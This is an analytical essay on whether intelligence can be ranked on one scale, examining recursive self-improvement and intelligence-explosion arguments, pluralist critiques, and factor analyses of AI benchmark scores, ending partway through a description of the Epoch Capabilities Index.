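# Is intelligence a ladder? The case against recursive self-improvement as a model of intelligence, and the liquid and rainforest alternatives

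## The self-improvement argument and the ladder it assumes

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI. Many people who work on AI expect that this process, once strong enough, will cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-feeding rise in AI ability. They expect the rise to lead to superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all kinds of intellectual work. The idea is about sixty years old, and it now underlies much company strategy and most proposals to slow AI down.

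The usual version of the self-improvement argument treats intelligence as a ladder, a single scale on which every mind can be ranked. Once an AI is high enough on that scale, it can make itself more intelligent, and then do so repeatedly. Some critics reply that this process would eventually stall, while others think intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale.

### Good's argument

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of that long paper concerns the brain, and how assemblies of neurons might carry meaning. Good guessed that the first machine of this kind would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which has aged rather well. The explosion itself takes up only a few sentences:

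1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who quotes that forecast in the essay *Technological Singularity*, complained that Good had not gone on to the disturbing conclusion that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.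 Good's forecast did not come true, but that is only weak evidence against his argument, which is only about what would happen if someone built the machine.

The steps up to the third are close to true by definition. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs machines far better than people do, then it can presumably design something better than itself. The first doubtful step is the explosion, which requires this process to repeat. Good left that requirement implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, makes it explicit. One AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each has to be better than the last at AI research in particular.

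Repetition alone doesn't give an explosion either. Suppose the first successor gains 10 points on some measure of ability, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too fast and that the rounds not take too long. Good gave no reason to expect either, yet he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

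Good's definition requires the machine to surpass people at *everything*, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. A machine could be superb at designing AI and mediocre at law or nursing, and the definition excludes it. Readers who think of intelligence as a single quantity will hardly notice this assumption.

### A line of minds

The best-known picture of intelligence as a single line comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. Bostrom suggests that most people imagine a line with the village idiot at one end and a great physicist, such as Albert Einstein or Ed Witten, far away at the other. Bostrom's own line starts at zero. After many years of hard work, AI reaches the level of a mouse and can find its way through a cluttered room as well as a mouse can. After many more years it reaches the level of a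 chimpanzee, and after still more years that of the village idiot. It then passes Witten "a few moments later", without stopping at the human level.

Bostrom argues that the last stretch is short by comparing Witten with Kanzi, an ape who learned about 200 symbols. Their brains are basically alike, though one is somewhat larger and perhaps wired a little differently. Only about 250,000 generations separate them from their common ancestor, and complicated biological machinery takes a long time to evolve, so the changes that led from broken-off branches to ballistic missiles must have been fairly minor. If minor changes did that much, further changes could do a great deal more. Bostrom also argues that physics leaves room above human intelligence, since transistors switch billions of times a second, compared with perhaps 200 firings for a neuron, and a computer can fill a warehouse because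 it doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had been drawing much the same line since at least 2006. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky puts the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left-hand end, and the line continues far to the right. Yudkowsky justifies this by pointing out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

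Yudkowsky took this for a cultural gap between people who grew up on science fiction and people who didn't. It looks at least as much like a disagreement over what the line measures. Einstein and the village idiot are close together if it measures brain design, but far apart if it measures contributions to physics. Bostrom's "few moments" needs a third measure, the engineering work required to get an AI from one point to the next, and the anatomy of apes is weak evidence about that. So someone can accept the order of minds on the line without accepting the spacing, which is where the prediction of a sudden leap past humanity comes from.

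The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) criticizes Bostrom's graph by comparing it to a scale of loudness in decibels, on which it is easy to imagine the volume going up and up. He says a graph of this kind is equivalent to a ladder, which is how the drawing got that name.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Good wrote about machines designing machines. Today people use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three arrangements, and when they argue about whether it has begun, they often disagree about what the term means.

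**AI helps human researchers.** *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, calls this "weak recursion", in which a technology serves as a key input to better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron tools to make more and stronger iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Researchers have used AI this way for years, to find better training algorithms in 2016 and a faster method of matrix multiplication, the basic operation of neural networks, in 2022.

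**AI does all the research.** An AI plans and carries out the development of its successor without needing humans. The same essay calls this "strong recursion" and adds that, as far as anyone knows, no technology has ever done it. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls it "easy" RSI because a laboratory only replaces its human researchers with artificial ones. The old model trains a new one from scratch.

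**One system rewrites itself.** The forum post uses "hard" RSI only for an AI that changes its own architecture, not just the numerical settings that training adjusts, and becomes more efficient while keeping its memories and goals. The post's author suspects that neural networks may be unable to do this at all.

A commenter under the post objects that these cases lie on a continuum, and asks how little humans must be involved before it counts as recursive self-improvement. The step from helping humans to replacing them does seem gradual, since it can happen one task at a time. But the last few tasks may matter disproportionately. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that when machines do 95% of a process, the other 5% can determine the speed of the whole.

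Good's argument requires only that AI do all the research. It doesn't require a machine that modifies itself, though popular accounts often describe one, so doubts about whether neural networks could rewrite themselves don't weaken the argument.

Definitions also differ over whether RSI must lead to an explosion. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, lists five types of RSI, ranging from productivity gains for human researchers, through growing autonomy, to a runaway loop. The runaway type differs from the others in that each improvement makes the next one easier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for any degree of AI involvement and includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. The broader usage is safer because, if the term implies an explosion, evidence that AI is helping to build AI can be mistaken for evidence that an explosion is under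 way.

### Three claims inside the ladder

The ladder picture bundles together three claims:

- **One scale.** Minds can be ranked from lower to higher in general intelligence.
- **Means to climb.** A higher position on the scale supplies the means of reaching a still higher one.
- **A self-sustaining climb.** Past some point the process keeps itself going, and needs no further push from outside.

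A mind can rank high in intelligence without being able to make itself more intelligent. Humans have long ranked above chimpanzees on Bostrom's line without learning to build better brains. *Iron Makes Iron* notes that each generation passes more knowledge to its children but does not design their brains to be superior. Even a mind that can improve itself can get stuck, as in the case of the shrinking gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points.

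A self-improvement loop could also sustain itself without a general scale of intelligence. Each system could build a successor that is better at AI research, while other abilities improved more slowly or not at all. Skill at AI research would grow explosively, but this would not necessarily produce superintelligence, in the sense of superiority at nearly everything. The argument depends on the single scale to get from "better at building AI" to "better at everything".

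The climb is supposed to become self-sustaining at some threshold. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes an explosion that may begin once a system reaches "a critical level of self-improvement capability". In Vinge's novels, as summarised in the blog post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it passes a certain level. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose objections are collected in the review, asks why that level should happen to be near the human one.

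A fair answer to Walsh's question is that humans currently build AI, so the point at which machines can take over that work is defined by comparison with humans. The human level need not be special in itself. But this threshold only marks a change in who does the work. Whether ability also begins to grow in a different way at that point depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, which has to be studied with growth equations and measurement.

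### Two objections that people run together

Walsh's list, as Everitt and colleagues report it, includes two very different objections. One is that nobody quite knows how to measure intelligence, so growth that looks explosive on one measure can look ordinary on another, and "more intelligent" may not name a definite quantity at all. The other is that improvements may get harder and harder to find, which would weaken the self-improvement loop.

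Naam presses the objection that the loop is too weak, and estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A purer example, because it keeps intelligence as a single number, is Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk simulates an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. Its intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1, the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are worth testing, the agent picks a productive one with probability

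β + (1 − β)r.

When nearly every hypothesis is worthless, r is close to zero and a superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) succeeds about nine times as often as an ordinary one (β = 0.1). The advantage can't exceed nine times, the ratio of the two values of β, and it falls to about 1.7 times when half the hypotheses are good. Each test also takes the same time whichever agent chooses it. Even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish with slow physical experiments, compared with 9.4 with fast digital ones.

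Luuk's limit comes partly from the model's set-up, in which minds can only choose among tests and cannot invent a quicker one. Luuk also grants that the limit is weaker for purely digital work, and much of AI research is digital. Still, the example shows that a model can rank minds on a single scale of intelligence and also limit how much faster the higher ones make discoveries.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves and finds it plausible that fully automating the research could bring exponential growth, but denies that automating AI research is sufficient for superintelligence across all domains. This position is compatible with believing that the loop is as strong as its keenest advocates suppose. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a more fundamental objection, rejecting the idea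 that intelligence is a single linear quantity. The essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* rejects it too, and also criticizes the habit of grading AI models as preschoolers, then schoolchildren, then clever high-school students, as though these were points on a single scale.

The two objections call for different evidence. A measurement showing that AI has doubled the pace of AI research would count against the view that the loop is weak, but would leave open whether the resulting systems are better at everything or only at some things. A list of silly mistakes by a brilliant system would suggest that it is better only at some things, but would leave open whether the loop is weak. Some evidence fits both objections. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a blog post from July 2026, quotes Clifford Sosin's remark that people had expected machines to cross some line and then take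 off, and got a tool that was startlingly good and "somehow, incremental". We would expect that result if the loop were weak or if there were no line to cross.

### A liquid and a rainforest

Those who reject the ladder need an alternative, and two images, a liquid and a rainforest, can illustrate one. In the liquid picture, AI ability spreads across tasks like water poured over an uneven table. It covers some tasks early and leaves others dry for a long time, and it does not become a different kind of thing at any particular depth.

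In the rainforest picture, kinds of intelligence resemble species adapted to different niches. A jaguar does not rank above an orchid, and a new species may thrive in one part of the forest and die in another. Because this picture has no overall ranking, an AI could outdo every human in many niches without being the highest mind.

The liquid and rainforest pictures of intelligence don't settle how fast AI will improve. Water can flood a table in seconds, and a newly arrived species can overrun a forest, so someone who replaces the ladder with either picture still has to ask how much each improvement helps an AI make the next one.

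## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

The ladder argument begins with the claim that every mind has a place on one scale of general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, calls this the linear model. "Linear" here means that minds fall into a single order, not that progress is steady, so people who expect exponential growth can hold a linear model too. People who expect an intelligence explosion more or less have to hold one, because a graph of the explosion plots intelligence against time. If minds can't be ordered from less to more intelligent, the rising curve must show something other than intelligence.

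### The case against a linear model

In the usual story, AI passes through three stages: narrow AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and superintelligence. Narrow AI does one kind of task, perhaps very well, while AGI can do roughly what a human can. A chess program ranks below humans in this story, even though it beats all of them at chess, because it can't do anything else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think "human level" is a poor benchmark, partly because the standard changes. People treated chess as a high point of human intellect until computers mastered it, and then decided it didn't count for much. The benchmark also favours the species that chose it. Apes presumably have general intelligence, but nobody uses them as the benchmark. Humans have small working memories, do arithmetic slowly and can't sense electric fields in water, and they would achieve very few of their goals at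 the bottom of the sea.

Suppose someone devises a formula, Model X, to measure intelligence. They list every kind of mental task, give each a weight, test a system on all of them and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for doing very badly at something important. The system scores 3.56. Someone else can always come up with a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any such number is arbitrary and more precise than is justified.

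We could rank minds with a single number if one capacity underlay all their skills. We could then compare Model X and Model Y the way we compare two thermometers for accuracy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is such a capacity. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes an enormous amount of processing, but it's hard to see what capacity it shares with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude much of what human minds do, but including it would mean deciding how much it counts. IQ tests don't solve this problem, because even if they track some broader ability in humans, they may not track it in machines. Language models can already score above the human average on these tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be absurd to declare human-level AGI on that basis.

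One proposed alternative defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Under this definition, intelligence comes in degrees, but along a huge number of dimensions, and no one list of them is the correct one.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", AIs that far exceed humans at some things and fall well short at others. Schneider uses "hyperintelligence" to cover both savant systems and superintelligence. Examples of savant systems include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, which surpassed people in several ways but struggled with tasks as basic as counting. These chatbots would have to get worse at some things to behave just like a normal human, which Schneider calls "strict AGI".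 AI could therefore reach superintelligence without passing through a humanlike stage, and people waiting for that stage as a warning may not get one.

Someone who believes in a single scale can accept all of this. Climbers can take different paths up a mountain, but everyone who reaches the top passes the three-quarter mark. Likewise, an AI could reach an overall human level with a very inhuman mix of strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this comparison to show that their view goes further, since they deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

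They note that many autistic people object to the idea of a "savant", and they also offer their own terms. An intelligence is *familiar* if it thinks the way we do and *strange* if it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either. These terms are explicitly about likeness to humans, while "human level" measures the same thing but sounds objective.

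A mistake that no human would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, doesn't by itself show that an AI is far below us, though on a linear model it seems to. Researchers can cause an image classifier to mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no human eye would notice. But humans fall for optical illusions, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. One superb score also doesn't show that an AI has broad ability.

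They then predict that AI with some gaps is much more likely than a superintelligence that outdoes humans at virtually everything, because AI has a different architecture from ours and so will probably keep different weaknesses. This prediction could be wrong even if they are right to reject a single scale.

### Weights and dominance

Two tasks are enough to reproduce the conflict between Model X and Model Y. Suppose system A scores 9 on the first task and 4 on the second, B scores 6 and 7, and C scores 10 and 8.

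| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average if task 1 counts for two-thirds | Average if task 1 counts for one-third | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8 |

If the first task has weight w, between 0 and 1, and the second has weight 1 − w, then A's total is 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w and B's is 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w. A is ahead only when w is more than one half, and nothing about A or B determines what w should be.

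C's total is 8 + 2w, which is more than A's by 4 − 3w and more than B's by 1 + 3w. Both gaps are always at least 1. C also wins if we judge each system by its worst result. C *dominates* A and B, meaning that it is at least as good at every task considered and better at some. Our choice of scoring can therefore change only the order of A and B, since C ranks above both either way.

Another problem with averages is that they treat test scores as amounts. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay on the blog Notes from the Circus, argues that nobody has justified doing this with intelligence. It draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that amounts of a true quantity can be both ordered and added together, as lengths can. An IQ score only gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group, so someone who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone who scores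 70. The essay compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

Suppose the second task in the table has a scale like that, and someone relabels its scores so that 4 stays at 4, 7 becomes 12 and 8 becomes 20. The scores keep their order, but A and B, who tied at 6.5 under equal weights, now average 6.5 and 9. C still dominates both, because dominance depends only on the order of scores within each task.

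If minds can be ranked but the gaps between them can't be measured, we can't tell whether growth in intelligence is speeding up or slowing down. A series of machines that gain 10, 5 and 2.5 points is no different from a series that gains 10, 20 and 40, because in both series each machine ranks above the last. So an intelligence explosion has to be an explosion in something with real units, such as the amount of research done in a year.

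Some people have used money as the scale, which has real units. According to documents that the essay cites, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This gives a clear number, but earnings can fall without any loss of intelligence, as when machine translation pushes down translators' pay.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the most careful attempt to turn general intelligence into a number. Their 2007 measure has the form

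Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(μ, π)

where π is an agent and μ is an environment that a computer could simulate. V is the reward that the agent can expect to earn there, and w is the environment's weight, which is larger for simpler environments. The sum runs over all such environments. It is a weighted average like those in the table, with infinitely many tasks.

The weights are again the problem, because they depend on how simple each environment is. That depends in turn on which formal computer, or reference machine, is used to describe the environment, and there is no principled way to choose one. As Notes from the Circus recounts, Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that switching reference machines can change how agents rank. With some machines, Hutter's theoretically perfect agent scores close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

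Dominance can't rank agents across every possible environment, because for any two agents that behave differently, someone could design one environment that rewards the first and punishes the second, and another that does the reverse. Anyone who claims that one agent dominates another therefore has to specify the tasks.

### Realists and pluralists

People who argue over the weights may disagree about whether there is anything to measure. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum between two views that AI researchers often hold without stating.

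*Intelligence realists* believe that intelligence is a single universal process, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how well they approximate it. *Intelligence pluralists* believe there are many such processes, each of which makes sense only in the surroundings that produced it. They regard comparisons of intelligence between different kinds of system as impossible or meaningless. Many researchers hold views in between. Someone might believe in a universal process, for instance, but test each ability separately because nobody yet knows how to measure the whole.

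The desert ant finds its way home over featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which direction. This method would work badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that the best way to navigate depends on the creature and the place. Realists answer that ants and humans use different equipment to solve the same abstract problem of planning a route under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that human observers impose the description "route planning", and that the ant has no such problem.

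The realist seems to have the stronger argument here, since we can ask how well any creature gets home without supposing that it thinks about routes. But realism alone doesn't imply that intelligence is a ladder. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that someone can believe in an optimal form of intelligence without believing that all systems can be ranked on one scale, because different systems may be optimal under different limits on their resources.

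If pluralists count every mental strategy that works in its own niche as intelligence, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that pluralists would do better to study other properties, such as how dangerous one system is to another.

They also report that realists tend to worry about superintelligence, while pluralists tend to give priority to harms in particular areas, such as biased software in criminal justice. This is plausible as a description of researchers, but the logical link between pluralism and worrying less about superintelligence is weaker. A virus can kill people without ranking above them on any scale of intelligence. Even the strictest pluralist can see that a computer wins at chess, and dominance requires only task-by-task comparisons of that sort.

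### Larger-than-human machines

In an April Fools' Day parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) offered seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One parodies the objection that intelligence has no single measure. In it, they complain that people who predict supersized machines never say whether "human-level largeness" means height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size in narrow dimensions, and they conclude that future machines will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, "just as they are today".

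The conclusion is absurd because some machines are larger than people on every measure that anyone cares about. A container ship is longer, heavier and bulkier than any person, so it dominates, as system C does. A lamp post is taller than a person but much thinner, so whether it is "larger" depends on how much we care about height. The parody refutes the argument that, because intelligence has no single measure, no machine could clearly exceed us. It doesn't show whether future AI will compare with humans as a ship does or as a lamp post does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be more like the lamp post, far ahead of us on some measures and behind on others.

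The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar reply in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He treats intelligence as a concept like strength, a convenient shorthand for many abilities that usually go together. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and anything similar. People still talk about strength even though there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting.

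Alexander describes a "strength explosion" in which steroids are locked in a box with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it, take them and become stronger. The example is contrived, but it shows that a self-improvement loop doesn't require strength to be a single exact quantity. Alexander says this makes an intelligence explosion a coherent idea but doesn't show that one will happen.

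Yudkowsky, who drew the line of minds from the mouse to Einstein and beyond, also rejects the simple version of the scale. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning against superintelligence. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the book's website, says that intelligence is complicated, that it is not a single quantity, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But it argues that the same is true of animal intelligence, and a clear gap still separates humans from chimpanzees. Another gap could open between humans and a more capable AI, and nothing guarantees that the limits on AI are close to the human range.

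This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that complexity makes us safe, but it establishes less than ranking minds on one scale seemed to. Without that scale, we have one example of a large gap between species and the possibility of a second, but no way to measure how far away the second is.

### No blatant deficiencies

A list of AI's failures might show when it has passed humans, even if a weighted total can't. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* accepts that intelligence has many facets, and defines AGI as the point at which AI has no blatant deficiencies left compared with humans. It compares this point to the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, which comes even though nobody could say exactly which day it is.

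This is close to a threshold of dominance, and it avoids the weights. The word "blatant" still requires someone to judge which failures are too small to matter. A bigger difficulty is the assumption that the day must come. AI could improve overall for decades and still keep one glaring weakness, as A would if its first score rose to 1,000 and its second stayed at 4.

Chimpanzees also pose a problem for the author, who says that an adult human isn't smarter than a chimpanzee in literally every way. By a strict standard of dominance, then, humans haven't passed chimpanzees. The author responds that this stopped mattering long ago, since humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. That reply is convincing, but it uses a different threshold, power over the world, which an AI might cross while still having plenty of deficiencies.

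A reader makes almost this point in a comment below the AGI Friday post. The reader expects AI systems to always do some things that look incredibly dumb to us and are also bad for them. Capable systems, the reader expects, will learn to work around their weaknesses, as people switch on the light when they enter a dark room. The reader still sees a risk of extinction, but thinks extinction would look weirder than in most stories, where the AI smoothly solves every problem.

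### A theory of betterness

In a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion", the economist Robin Hanson mocks the idea of recursive self-improvement. He imagines that someone discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to get better at health, wealth and organization, and also to make the theory itself better. After several rounds they can start better businesses or build better weapons, and soon they rule the world. In the parody, it therefore seems very important that whoever first discovers the theory should be nice.

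The joke is that "better" doesn't refer to any particular thing that anyone could increase. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Richard Hanania read the post aloud to Hanson and asked whether intelligence isn't more concrete than that. Hanson answered that some abstractions correspond to a knob we can turn, while others, such as the world being nicer, only summarize what we hope for. "Intelligence" may likewise just describe the ability to do many mental tasks. Walmart is highly intelligent in that sense, since its employees can do many things between them, but it can't become richer just by wanting to.

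Readers of the original post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, found the comparison unfair. One objected that a better cup of tea and a better car have no mechanism in common, whereas many kinds of intelligent behaviour might well share one. Another argued that nobody needs a theory of intelligence, because if a mind ran as software, its developers could add some neurons, see whether it ran mazes better, and keep the changes that worked.

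The readers have a point, and the history of AI has strengthened it. As Astral Codex Ten emphasizes, developers found that more computing power and training data made language models better at a wide range of tasks at once. That looks a lot like a single general ability that can be increased. But people increase it by spending money on chips and data, while the ladder model requires the machine to increase its own ability, and to increase it further each time.

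Hanson's parody therefore tests whether intelligence helps produce more intelligence, which the size parody does not. Being large doesn't help anyone make larger things, so the container ship example isn't evidence either way. One can agree with Garfinkel and colleagues that machines could plainly surpass us, and with Hanson that nobody has yet explained why they would do so explosively.

### How much of the ladder falls

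The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, observes that Good's argument most naturally assumes an unambiguous concept of general intelligence. Several critics doubt the concept, Thorstad notes, but the paper grants it for the sake of argument and attacks the assumptions about growth instead. Thorstad returns to the concept when discussing very large growth figures. If someone claims that machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years, it is fair to ask what kind of intelligence they mean.

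Without a common scale, claims of that kind lose their meaning, and so do the distances between minds on the lines that Bostrom and Yudkowsky each drew. Being better at building AI would also no longer imply being better at everything.

Thorstad credits the philosopher David Chalmers with a possible way to restate the argument for recursive self-improvement without relying on general intelligence or ranking whole minds. This version needs one ability, perhaps programming, such that a system with more of it can build a successor with proportionately more again. It also needs another ability we care about, such as doing science, and a reason to think that this ability rises along with programming, or that a good enough programmer could build it into a successor. If the first ability explodes, so does the second. But each further ability needs its own evidence, and a link between programming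 and science is easier to believe in than one between programming and wisdom.

We can also still define a threshold by dominance. We list tasks, find the best human result on each, and ask whether one AI matches all of those results and beats some of them. We only need to rank the results within each task, without weighting the tasks or measuring results in units. People will disagree, though, about which tasks belong on the list.

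Superintelligence is usually defined as exceeding humans at *nearly* all intellectual work. This definition is less secure than full dominance because it depends on how tasks are counted. Suppose an AI beats humans at nine out of ten tasks, or 90%, and fails only at law. If law is then divided into eleven specialities and the AI fails at all of them, the figure falls to 45%, though the AI hasn't changed. Full dominance doesn't depend on such percentages, although a finer list of tasks can expose a weakness that doesn't show up in a coarser one.

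This kind of threshold marks an end point. An AI might reach it slowly, one task at a time, and crossing it need not trigger anything further. The point at which self-improvement sustains itself would be a different threshold, and it could come much earlier, since taking over AI research requires an AI to match humans only at the tasks that make up AI research. How far such an AI would still be from dominating the longer list depends on how closely its abilities rise together.

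## Whether AI abilities rise together

Even if intelligence has no single correct measure, one scale might still describe AI systems well. If every model that beats another at mathematics also beats it at law, programming and reading charts, it hardly matters how we weight these skills. We can check how nearly this holds because developers publish results on dozens of benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models.

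The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explained the pattern. Psychologists still argue over whether *g* is a real property of the mind or only a summary of the scores, and AI researchers who use the method face the same question.

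### How to extract a general factor

Suppose researchers give three tests to a group of people or models, and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. (A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two tests rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relation.) The researchers rescale each test so that its variance, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, is 1. The total variance of the three tests is then 3.

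Next they look for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies the most, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. This sum is the *first principal component*. The tests in the example are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is

(3 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6.

The 3 comes from the tests' own variances, and the 6 × 0.8 comes from the three pairs of tests, each counted twice. The first component therefore accounts for 2.6/3, or about 87%, of the total variance, and two smaller components account for the rest.

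If k tests all correlate at r, the first component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. Even with three unrelated tests, it would explain a third, so the percentage means little unless we know how many tests there were. With many tests, the share is close to r. Saying that one component explains 80% of the variance is then mostly another way of saying that the tests correlate at about 0.8, not further evidence about what causes the correlation.

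*Factor analysis*, a closely related method, separates the variance a test shares with the other tests from the variance specific to that test, and looks for factors behind only the shared part. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable. With either method, researchers usually keep a factor only if it is larger than the factors they get from a same-sized table of random numbers.

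### What the scores show

Several recent studies have applied these methods to language models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard whose operator runs the same tests on every model. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took scores from the same operator. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores mainly from developers' own reports. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, did the same but added public leaderboards, and their table of scores is only 23% full. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed its own database in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

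| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at different settings) | 12 | 79% for the first component |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | subsets of 84 | subsets of 133 | over 90% for two factors |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those from 2023 or later | about half for the first component |

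According to Krakauer, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance among people, so in most of these studies AI models look more one-dimensional than humans. The formula for equal correlations also fits rather well. Zhu's twelve benchmarks correlate at 0.79 on average, for which the formula gives a first component of about 81%.

A model's scores on some benchmarks predict its scores on others well enough to save money on testing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and estimated them from the rest, with a typical error of 4.6 points out of 100. Five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to estimate a model's other scores to within about 4 points. Abilities can also be closely correlated without being obviously related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examines a broad exam of academic knowledge and finds that ability on its science questions correlates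 at 0.965 with ability on the rest.

Researchers disagree more about how many smaller factors there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a first factor that explains almost 70% of the variance, and up to three factors larger than chance would produce. Zhu lists earlier studies that found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to researchers using the method without meeting its preconditions. One precondition is that the tests cover nearly every relevant kind of ability, but nobody knows what all those kinds are for AI.

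Zhu also ran a different kind of test, hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. Predictions from three factors beat predictions from one, but the improvement on benchmarks that imitate paid work was only about 4% of the variance, and it reversed when Zhu used another family of prediction methods. So there is probably something beyond the general factor, but little of it shows up in these scores.

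### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which was developed on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It is meant to compare models that have never taken the same test. Old benchmarks become too easy to separate good models, and new ones are so hard that old models would all score zero.

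Their solution is to estimate the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If α is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit higher scores 73%, and a model two units higher scores 88%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

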